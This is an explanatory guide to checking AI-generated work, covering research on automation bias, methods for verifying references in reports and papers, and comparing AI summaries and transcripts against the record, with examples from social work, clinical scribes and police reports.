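A reader who checks only what looks odd will miss the errors that look normal. Suppose a report contains 20 errors, of which 6 look odd and 14 look normal. She checks the 6, finds that all of them are wrong, and corrects them. She has caught only 30% of the errors, but her instinct seems to her to have been right every time. Unless somebody else discovers the other 14, a year of this may make her more confident but no better at spotting errors. Kelley and colleagues raise the same worry about people who wait for a suspicious result before they check.

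The wrong income in Mr Okafor's bursary letter was an error of this kind, because £24,100 is as believable as £21,400. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an idea of how much plausibility matters, although it tested language models rather than people. Five models looked for altered figures without access to the true ones. They detected 71–98% of the altered percentages, which had often shifted far enough to look absurd, but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. One of these amounts, Boeing's cost of goods sold, was changed by 12.8%, which left it well within the normal range for the industry. People might do better or worse than these models, but nobody can tell which of two believable figures is correct without looking it up.

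People tend to slow down and check when something is hard to work out. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers remove this sense of difficulty, and novices are especially likely to accept them. The registrar with the nursing report is a novice in this sense, even if he has approved many reports.

People who do catch errors often have something to compare the answer with. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces two examples from students' chat logs. In one, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student, who already had the right value, asked whether it wasn't 12.167. In the other, ChatGPT treated two sets as separate, but the student noticed that the number 6 belonged to both and understood the problem well enough to know that this mattered.

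Some results are more encouraging. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging experiment, 27 people judged 120 items each and were right 84% of the time. They scored between 86% and 91% on each of the three kinds of hallucination, all above their overall average, so they probably did worse on the items without hallucinations, wrongly flagging some of them. By contrast, Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex clinical cases. The difficulty of the material is one likely reason for the gap. The imaging experiment required a verdict on every item, so it did not test whether people would question one unprompted.

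### When nobody mentions errors

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 participants recruited online. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging dinner for a group. For each decision, participants had a brief with three requirements, and an assistant then recommended what to do. One of the assistant's three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. The brief for buying a smart lock, for instance, required installation within a week. Participants could find the error by comparing the answer with the brief, but the instructions never mentioned errors.

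Of these 180 people, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI. Yet participants sometimes accepted faulty answers unchanged. Some may have noticed a problem but accepted the answer anyway because they were not really buying a lock.

In a small pilot, 21 participants each saw one answer that broke a requirement in the brief and another that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement. Only one identified the factual error, which participants could not have found by checking the answer against the brief.

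In the main experiment, the assistant also asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to accept an error in a part of the answer that the questions had dealt with. The same could happen to the student who asked whether she could still appeal. A chatbot that first asked what she wanted to appeal against would be more likely to give her the right rule, but she might be less likely to check it.

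Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into the assistant's answers. Participants who accepted fewer errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those who accepted more tended to copy whole sections. They sometimes hesitated over an answer and asked the assistant a follow-up question, but still accepted the error.

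These are correlations, so making people edit more would not necessarily make them more accurate. But the logs do show that people can feel doubtful without checking. An office will learn more about whether staff review AI drafts from the edit history of a few documents than from asking the staff.

### Automation bias

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with an assistant stops people from trusting it too much. Psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant which answer to argue for. For one group, it argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions they discussed, and for another group it argued for the wrong answer each time. The researchers warned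 the students that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically.

On the fifth question the assistant always disagreed with the student. When the researchers chose a question the student was unsure about and gave no feedback on earlier answers, students adopted the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on the first four questions and 89% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. The students whose assistant had been wrong did rate it as wrong more often.

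A further experiment used a fifth question, which students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. This time the assistant argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the students.

| | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Correct answer shown after each question | 67% | 21% |

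Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. Students who received feedback learned to distrust the bad assistant, but those with the good one became easier to mislead when it made a mistake. Many offices resemble the condition without feedback, because a caseworker who approves a summary may never hear whether it was accurate.

Knowledge did help. Students answered the first question of the first two experiments confidently, and the assistant then changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where they were unsure, it was equally persuasive either way. The first two experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers had instructed it to be as persuasive as possible. An accidental error in a draft letter isn't backed by a deliberate attempt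 to persuade, so it may convince people less often.

Automation bias also depends on how much work a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A manager can do little about her staff's views of AI, but she can make corrections easier by putting the source document next to the draft.

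Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for experts at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers AI systems that explain their outputs, a broader class than language models. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. The registrar falls between these groups because he has a strong reason to get the nursing report right but lacks the experts' knowledge.

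### Warnings and AI literacy

Many chatbots display a line saying that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. People preferred instructions such as "verify the results" to general statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to verify them. Three of the paper's five authors work at Google, which has a commercial interest in displaying fewer warnings, and the other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute. Liking a notice is also no evidence that it changes what people do.

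Still, independent evidence suggests that general warnings achieve little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study it covers, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false statements influenced them as much as before. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task. "Check every date against the file" may therefore be more useful to a caseworker than "check carefully".

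The evidence on AI literacy training is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. An afternoon's training like the social work manager's could plausibly help or make no difference.

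Training might also make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. Using AI can improve people's work without improving their judgement of it, a gap that Fernandes and colleagues (cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026) summed up in the title "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". Most measures of AI literacy are badly suited to detecting such a gap because they rely on people's ratings of their own ability. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that 13 of the 16 scales in an earlier review did this, and only three tested ability. Staff who score highly on one of the 13 may simply be confident. The Georgia Tech exam question is a better model for employers, who could give staff a text with a known number of errors and count how many they find.

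## Checking references and cited facts in reports and academic work

The registrar who has to approve the report on a new nursing degree can check its references without knowing any nursing. Suppose the paragraph on simulated wards contains this sentence (the claim and the paper are both invented):

> Nurses who trained on simulated wards make 40% fewer medication errors in their first year of work (Harrow and Lindqvist, 2022).

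He asks four questions, in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Do its title, authors, date and identifier belong together?
3. Does it say what the report claims?
4. Does the claim matter to the report's conclusion?

The first two usually take a few minutes. The third requires some reading, and he may need an expert for the last two. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with computing dissertations, also ranks invented references by how hard they are to detect. At the medium level, a checker has to compare several details of the reference, and for the hardest cases he often needs the full text.

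### Whether the source exists

The registrar searches for the exact title in quotation marks, first in an ordinary search engine and then in Google Scholar or the library catalogue. If nothing comes up, he goes to the journal's website and opens the volume and issue given in the reference. If other articles occupy those pages, the reference is wrong, which a failed search alone would not prove.

This check catches most invented references. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 false references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found them after the papers passed peer review.

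| Type | Number | One of Ansari's examples | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real journal | The journal volume does not contain it |
| Partly corrupted | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year | The details differ from the publisher's page |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | An identifier that opens a paper with another title and other authors | The page that opens does not match the reference |
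| Placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname" | The reference itself |
| Invented but plausible title | 1 | A title close to a known researcher's real work | The researcher's list of publications does not contain it |

The proportions may differ elsewhere, since all 100 references came from one conference and one company's software, and Ansari sorted them alone. The categories also overlap. A total fabrication should have nothing in common with any real work, but some of the 66 carried a real paper's identifier. The method gave each reference a primary and a secondary label, which all but guaranteed Ansari's prominent finding that every reference combined two kinds of fault. The labels do show that 33 of the 100 references had an identifier leading to an unrelated paper, 4 as the main fault and 29 as the secondary one, so a working link is not enough to show that a reference is real.

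A failed search does not prove that a source is invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers on AI in which an earlier version of the same study had classified 939 citations as phantoms. The earlier version used text extracted from PDF files. The later version used the reference lists in the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 corresponded to a fabricated reference. It also found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, and the earlier version had missed all 13.

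The second version recorded failed lookups separately and never counted them as evidence that a work did not exist. The registrar can do the same by marking each reference "confirmed", "mismatch" or "not found". Books, older reports and articles in other languages often end up in the last group. He can take those to a librarian, who has access to more databases and knows how to search them. It may be quicker to ask whoever wrote the report for a copy of the source, since a writer who has read it can usually produce it.

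Finding a reference in another paper's reference list is weak evidence that the work exists. Ansari traced one of the 100 false references to an earlier preprint (a paper posted before peer review) that contained the same reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. The registrar should look for the paper itself, or at least for the publisher's page with its abstract.

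### Whether the details belong together

Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. A reader can look it up and compare the title, authors, year and journal on that page with the reference. The reader needs to check all four, because a corrupted reference usually has some correct details. At least nine of the 31 references in an editorial in a higher education journal were for articles that do not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

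A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the authors named in hallucinated references to real people, and found that these people had published 68.8% more than the authors named in comparable genuine references.

People are sometimes better at this comparison than software. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reports 13 fabricated citations, nine of which combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of authors flagged two of the nine, and the researchers found the other seven by reading the entries.

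Many mismatches are innocent, since a paper may appear online one year and in print the next, or as a preprint under a slightly different title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research and found that most of the suspicious ones were valid variants or ordinary mistakes, but 30 references in 14 papers contained fabricated information. If the details still identify one work, the registrar can simply correct the reference. If the title belongs to one paper and the authors or identifier to another, he should ask the writer which source they used.

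### Whether the source says what the report claims

Suppose Harrow and Lindqvist's paper exists and every detail of the citation is right. The registrar opens the paper, searches for "40%", and finds that students made 40% fewer errors in a simulated test at the end of their course. The paper contains nothing about their first year of work, so the report's sentence is an unsupported statement.

He can check the same few things in any paper: who took part, what the researchers measured, where the number appears, and whether the researchers were as definite as the report. He would need to ask someone in the nursing department whether the test was a fair measure of a nurse's competence and whether better studies contradict the result.

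Zhao and colleagues think that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented sources. They are also harder to detect, because a database can confirm that a paper exists but not that it supports a sentence. The problem remains even with search tools that retrieve academic papers before writing about them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A verification service flagged seven references as particularly suspicious, but all seven were to real works and had faulty details. Such tools can use ordinary code to confirm that they retrieved each cited paper, but that code doesn't check whether the model described the paper correctly. If the nursing report came from one of these tools, the registrar can spend less time checking whether its sources exist and more time checking whether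 they support its claims.

A US court case in 2026 involved both kinds of error. In new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, the Department of Health and Human Services required grant recipients to promote "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles. A lawyer for the organisations suing the department could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be "completely made up", and the other three had titles similar to articles in different journals, according to the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2026). Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the similar articles did not support the claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but the notices had cited it for a statement about adolescents' decisions.

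Judge Christopher Cooper described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His description is an inference, and the department did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment. On 19 August he blocked the new policy while the lawsuit continues. The references were only a small part of his reasoning, which also covered vague requirements and a lack of evidence for teaching only abstinence.

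Press reports of the ruling need the same check. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that the department had already cancelled 53 of the 67 grants, and that these stay cancelled unless the administration chooses to restore them. An official who read only the headline of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) could therefore cite a real article for the false claim that the court had saved the grants.

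### Whether the claim matters to the conclusion

If the nursing report recommends building a simulated ward because of the 40% figure, the registrar cannot approve it until somebody finds better evidence. If the figure is only background in the introduction, he can ask the writer to delete the whole sentence, since deleting only the reference would leave the claim unsupported.

Organisations that publish false references often say their conclusions still stand. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two cases in which the consulting firm Deloitte did this. The first case involved a 237-page report on welfare compliance for the Australian government, published in July 2025. A researcher noticed that it cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed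 that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, to help produce the report. It also said the corrections did not affect the findings. It gave the government a partial refund, which Ansari puts at A$98,000.

The second was a 526-page health workforce plan, for which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan drew on invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, was listed as one of seven co-authors of a paper that does not exist. She had worked with only three of the other six. Deloitte Canada said that AI did not write the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. By late November 2025 nobody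 had announced a refund.

Deloitte may be right that both sets of conclusions still hold. But a cost-effectiveness analysis relies on its sources as evidence, so if one is false, a client should ask what other evidence supports the result. A subject expert can judge whether that evidence is enough.

NeurIPS also argued that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper. In a statement reproduced in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the conference suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Ansari replies that references are meant to show that earlier work supports a claim, and that readers cannot check or build on a source that does not exist. The NeurIPS argument is reasonable for a mathematical proof, which does not depend on the reference list, but a policy report often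 has little support for its claims except its sources. Even a harmless false reference suggests that nobody opened the source before publication, which is a good reason to check the rest of the list.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five occasions on which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments, South Africa's among them.

### Facts that come without a reference

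Many reports state facts without citing a source. West Midlands Police, in England, wrote an intelligence report before Aston Villa's home match against Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The force used the claim to help justify banning Maccabi's supporters from the Villa match, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

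The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly told MPs that the force had not used AI. He then wrote to the chair of the Home Affairs Committee, admitting that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and saying that he and an assistant chief constable had only just learned this (The JC's *West Midlands Police apologise for using AI in dodgy dossier*). In January 2026 the home secretary said that she had lost confidence in him, after the chief inspector of constabulary criticised the force for neglecting "important matters of detail" (The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*). The invented match was one of several failings, as the inspector also found that the force had not engaged enough with the Jewish community before the ban.

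An officer with no knowledge of football could have looked up the match in West Ham's list of past fixtures. A checker can likewise search the text of a judgment for a quotation, or look up a statistic in the tables of the office that produced it. Asking the chatbot again is no substitute, because it may repeat the error. If the writer cannot say where a fact came from and the checker cannot find it in an original record, it should come out of the report.

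### How common false references are

Three large audits from 2026 looked for false references in published research and preprints. Their results appear inconsistent because they counted different things. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues (2026) covered biomedical papers. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own software, RefChecker, on papers from AI and computer security conferences.

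| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a biomedical archive | Titles that match no known work, above the level before ChatGPT | About 146,932 in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in PubMed Central that carried a PubMed identifier | Titles missing from four databases | 4,046 in 2,810 papers, from January 2023 to February 2026 |
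| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four conferences | Works that do not exist, and real works with substantially wrong authors | Usually below 1% of references |

Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall rate of hallucinated references without judging whether any particular reference was false. Some genuine references never match a database because they are oddly formatted or nobody has indexed the work. The share that failed to match was fairly steady until late 2022, so the researchers treated it as the normal error rate and counted only the later increase. For example, if 1% of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% fail now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.4%. By August 2025, the estimates ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law.

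Zhao and colleagues reached the figure of 146,932 by assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. They consider it conservative because their matching allowed for misspelt titles. They also accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so they could have missed invented titles that were cited repeatedly.

Two of the audits covered PubMed Central, yet their rates differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. An average paper in their audit had about 39 references with a PubMed identifier, so the rate per reference was

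51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%

Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive a few months earlier, about 20 times as much. The Lancet audit left out all references without an identifier, which probably explains much of the gap. An invented paper has no PubMed record of its own, so a reference to it may well lack an identifier. The audit also measured how often a flagged reference really was fabricated (91% of the time), but not how many fabrications it missed.

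The two counts for NeurIPS 2025 also differ. GPTZero found false references in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned, about 1%, and its staff confirmed each reference by hand. Russinovich and colleagues report that about 5% of NeurIPS papers had at least two, but they describe their cases as "likely" hallucinations and include real papers cited with badly wrong author lists.

The growth in fabricated references is easier to establish than how common they are. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These figures do not prove that a language model invented any particular reference. Zhao and colleagues found more false references in fields that use language models more, but Topaz and colleagues note that deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) can also produce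 them.

All these rates describe papers whose authors had a chance to remove the errors. References straight from a chatbot can be much worse. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of references were hallucinated. Newer models that search before answering should do better.

### How many references to check

A low rate per reference can still mean a high risk for a whole list. If each reference has a 1% chance of being fabricated, it has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 40 references in a list are genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, about 0.67. The chance of at least one fabrication is therefore

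1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

The next table gives the same calculation for other lists, using the estimates for PubMed Central and SSRN as the lowest and highest rates.

| Rate per reference | 20 references | 40 references | 100 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 5% | 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 1.91% | 32% | 54% | 85% |

This assumes that fabrications are spread randomly across lists, but in practice they cluster. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, two papers accounted for 11 of the 13 fabrications. Suppose nine writers in ten never invent a reference and the tenth invents 10% of theirs. The average rate is still 1%, but only about one in ten lists of 40 references would contain a fabrication, and those lists would have four on average. Clustering therefore makes a list with no fabrications more likely, and makes finding one fabrication a stronger sign that the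 list contains others.

Checking a sample is risky. If two of 40 references are false and the registrar picks ten at random, the chance that he misses both is

(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.56, or 56%

He would do better to check that all 40 references exist and that their details match, which might take an hour or two. He can then read the sources for the claims the conclusion depends on, which may be only five or six.

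### Checking with software

Software can shorten the first check of a reference list. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Of the references, 33 were invented or otherwise faulty and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Faulty references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
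| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At best, only about half of a tool's flags were correct, even though a third of the references were faulty. False alarms would be a much larger share in an ordinary list. If 10 of 1,000 references were fabricated and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 500 sound ones. (The audit by Russinovich and colleagues ignored small errors such as a wrong year, which should have reduced false alarms.)

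RefChecker's result is more informative when it accepts a reference than when it flags one. In the test, 35 of the 36 references it accepted were sound. The registrar could run the tool first, set aside the references it accepts, and look up the rest himself. He should not accuse anybody because of a flag alone. Badalova and Mayr add that AI text detectors do not help here, because they do not check whether a reference exists.

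### Rules at arXiv and ACL

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post preprints, now threatens authors with a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Hallucinated references are one example of such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Tay notes that the announcement came in a thread on X by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, and not on a formal policy page. Dietterich also explained the policy to *Nature*, so Tay advises researchers to treat it as real.

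arXiv has reason to put the duty on authors, since its moderators do not systematically check reference lists. They rejected a disproportionate share of papers with false references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still got through.

Before its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, ran an automated check on the final versions of papers it had already accepted. Senior organisers reviewed every flagged reference and confirmed that more than 100 papers cited works that do not exist. ACL rejected all of these papers, regardless of whether a person or a model had invented the references. It later confirmed that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process. Another conference, ICLR, has hired GPTZero to check submissions during peer review, the company's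 Edward Tian told Fortune (2026).

Journals have been slower to deal with papers already in print. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. In one of those papers, 18 of 30 references were fake. Other papers already cite some of the fabricated works, and some appear in systematic reviews that doctors use to choose treatments.

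## Checking summaries and transcripts against the record

The registrar could look up a journal article, but nobody can look up yesterday's home visit. Whoever checks a summary of it has only the record, which may be a recording, a transcript, handwritten notes or the memory of somebody who was there. The check has to run in both directions:

1. Take each statement in the summary and find it in the record. This catches unsupported statements.
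2. Take each important fact in the record and find it in the summary. This catches omissions.

Reviewers usually check only the summary against the record, if they check at all. They can easily miss an omission this way, like the missing carers' supplement in Mr Okafor's letter, because no sentence in the summary prompts them to look for it. Checking the record against the summary means going through the whole record, which is the work the office bought the tool to avoid.

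### A worked example

Suppose a university disability adviser records a meeting with a student called Leah, and a tool drafts a summary for her file. Both texts here are invented. This is the record, shortened:

> Leah has epilepsy. Her last seizure was on 3 October, in the library. Her new medication keeps her awake, and she has missed four morning seminars. She asked for exams that start after 11 a.m. She doesn't want her tutors to know the diagnosis. This month she has thought about leaving the course "most days". She was late today because of the bus.

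And this is the summary:

> Leah has epilepsy and had a seizure in the library on 3 October. Her new medication affects her sleep, and she has missed four morning seminars. She has occasionally thought about leaving the course. She would like exams to start after 11 a.m., and her doctor supports this.

The adviser starts with the statements in the summary.

| Statement in the summary | What the record contains | Result |
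|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy, with a seizure in the library on 3 October | The same | Supported |
| Poor sleep and four missed seminars | The same | Supported |
| "Occasionally" thought about leaving | "Most days" this month | Softened |
| Would like exams after 11 a.m. | The same | Supported |
| Her doctor supports this | Nothing about a doctor's view | Unsupported |

The softened fact is easy to miss because someone reading quickly sees "leaving the course" in both texts and ticks it off. The adviser therefore has to compare how strong the wording is as well as what it is about.

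Next she goes through the record and marks every fact that could change what somebody does for Leah. It is better to do this before reading the summary, because the summary can influence her view of what matters. She then looks for each marked fact in the summary and finds that Leah's wish to keep the diagnosis from her tutors is missing. If the summary went to the department like this, her tutors would all learn the diagnosis. The summary also leaves out the bus, but that would not change what anyone does for Leah.

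A transcript can be wrong, as the date of birth in Mrs Hall's notes was, and the two-way check will not reveal that. In *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), the transcription program Whisper did well on body-camera audio from routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases or missed key details. Using a language model to tidy the transcript can introduce further errors, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026). The adviser should check the most important facts against the recording.

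### Social work

Many British social workers now use tools like this. In 2025, 85 councils used one of them, Magic Notes, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), a social care organisation.

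Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker found a mention of suicidal ideation in a draft, although the client had never talked about it. Another social worker in the article had seen a child's file with wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the note properly.

The institute's Oliver Bruff told a webinar that some people spent two minutes checking a draft for glaring errors, while others went through it line by line and saved no time (transcript in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). None of the 39 people he interviewed thought that errors in their own work had reached the official record, but some had seen likely errors in their colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but it seems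 more likely that some had missed their own errors.

Interviews cannot establish an error rate, and councils' own evaluations seldom do, since they tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records.

### Health

Better figures come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to appointments and draft clinical notes, which doctors then correct and approve. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 volunteer doctors used one scribe to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the appointment.

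| Type of error | Drafts affected (of 356) | Drafts where it could cause serious harm if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something from the visit recorded wrongly or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Excluding the last row, the doctors reported 138 problems. Of these, 64 were omissions, including a third of the problems in the serious category. Somebody who checked only the statements in the drafts would have missed every omission and found at most the other 74 problems. The figure for unfair treatment is hard to interpret because a difference between, for example, summaries about men and women rarely shows in a single note.

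The doctors relied on their own knowledge of the visit, so they did not count anything they had forgotten, and the real rates are probably higher. Editing data show that doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged is not necessarily careless, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported fault.

Ontario tested more products, but on only two conversations. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Auditor General of Ontario examined how the province's procurement agency had approved 20 AI scribes. The agency sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 scribes made things up, including treatment steps such as a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental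 health in at least one test, including six that missed them in both.

These are percentages of products, so they do not mean that 45% of notes contain a hallucination. They may also make the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times. The agency approved all 20 products anyway. Accuracy made up 4% of the total score, and a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed.

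The audit's chart lists only the six scribes that failed both tests under "incomplete information". A summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, therefore gives the share of scribes with omissions as 30%, although 85% missed something important at least once, an example of how people soften facts too. The institute usefully cautions that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that such tools change quickly.

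### Policing

Draft One, made by the American company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft police reports from body-camera audio. It does not process the video, according to the digital rights group EFF. If an officer sees a knife and nobody mentions it, the knife will be missing from both the transcript and the draft. Comparing the two would not reveal the omission, so the officer has to add the knife from memory or from the video.

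The criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without telling them which ones involved AI. Officers had used the AI tool Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools. The supervisors could not identify these reports. They rated them less complete and less accurate than the others, and the difference in accuracy was enough to move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet they approved about 22% of each kind.

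The accuracy result is not strong by itself. The researchers compared six ratings, and one difference of that size (p = 0.038) could easily arise by chance among six, although all six differences were in the same direction. The ratings also measure impressions of accuracy, not errors counted against the footage. The approval figures matter more to an office that relies on managers to catch what staff miss, because these managers noticed that something was missing but this made no difference to what they approved.

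The most famous error in an AI-written police report is obvious without checking the record. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a Heber City Police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog*. In an earlier article, The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the city's police chief tells the story about another department, where his son-in-law works, and blames *Harry Potter*. The accounts conflict, so nobody should cite either one without seeing the police report.

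A plausible addition to a summary or transcript is more dangerous than an obviously absurd one. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* mentions a hallucination in a witness statement drafted by an experimental tool called ADA, and points out that additions and omissions can make a weak case look strong or a strong one weak.

### Whether people's notes are any better

Human note-takers also forget things, mishear them and write up their notes late at night. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the Ada Lovelace study, Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, accepts that AI summaries used responsibly may be as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council, told the CELCIS webinar that Magic Notes had made the council's case records more detailed and accurate, which matters to adults who come back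 years later to read about their childhoods.

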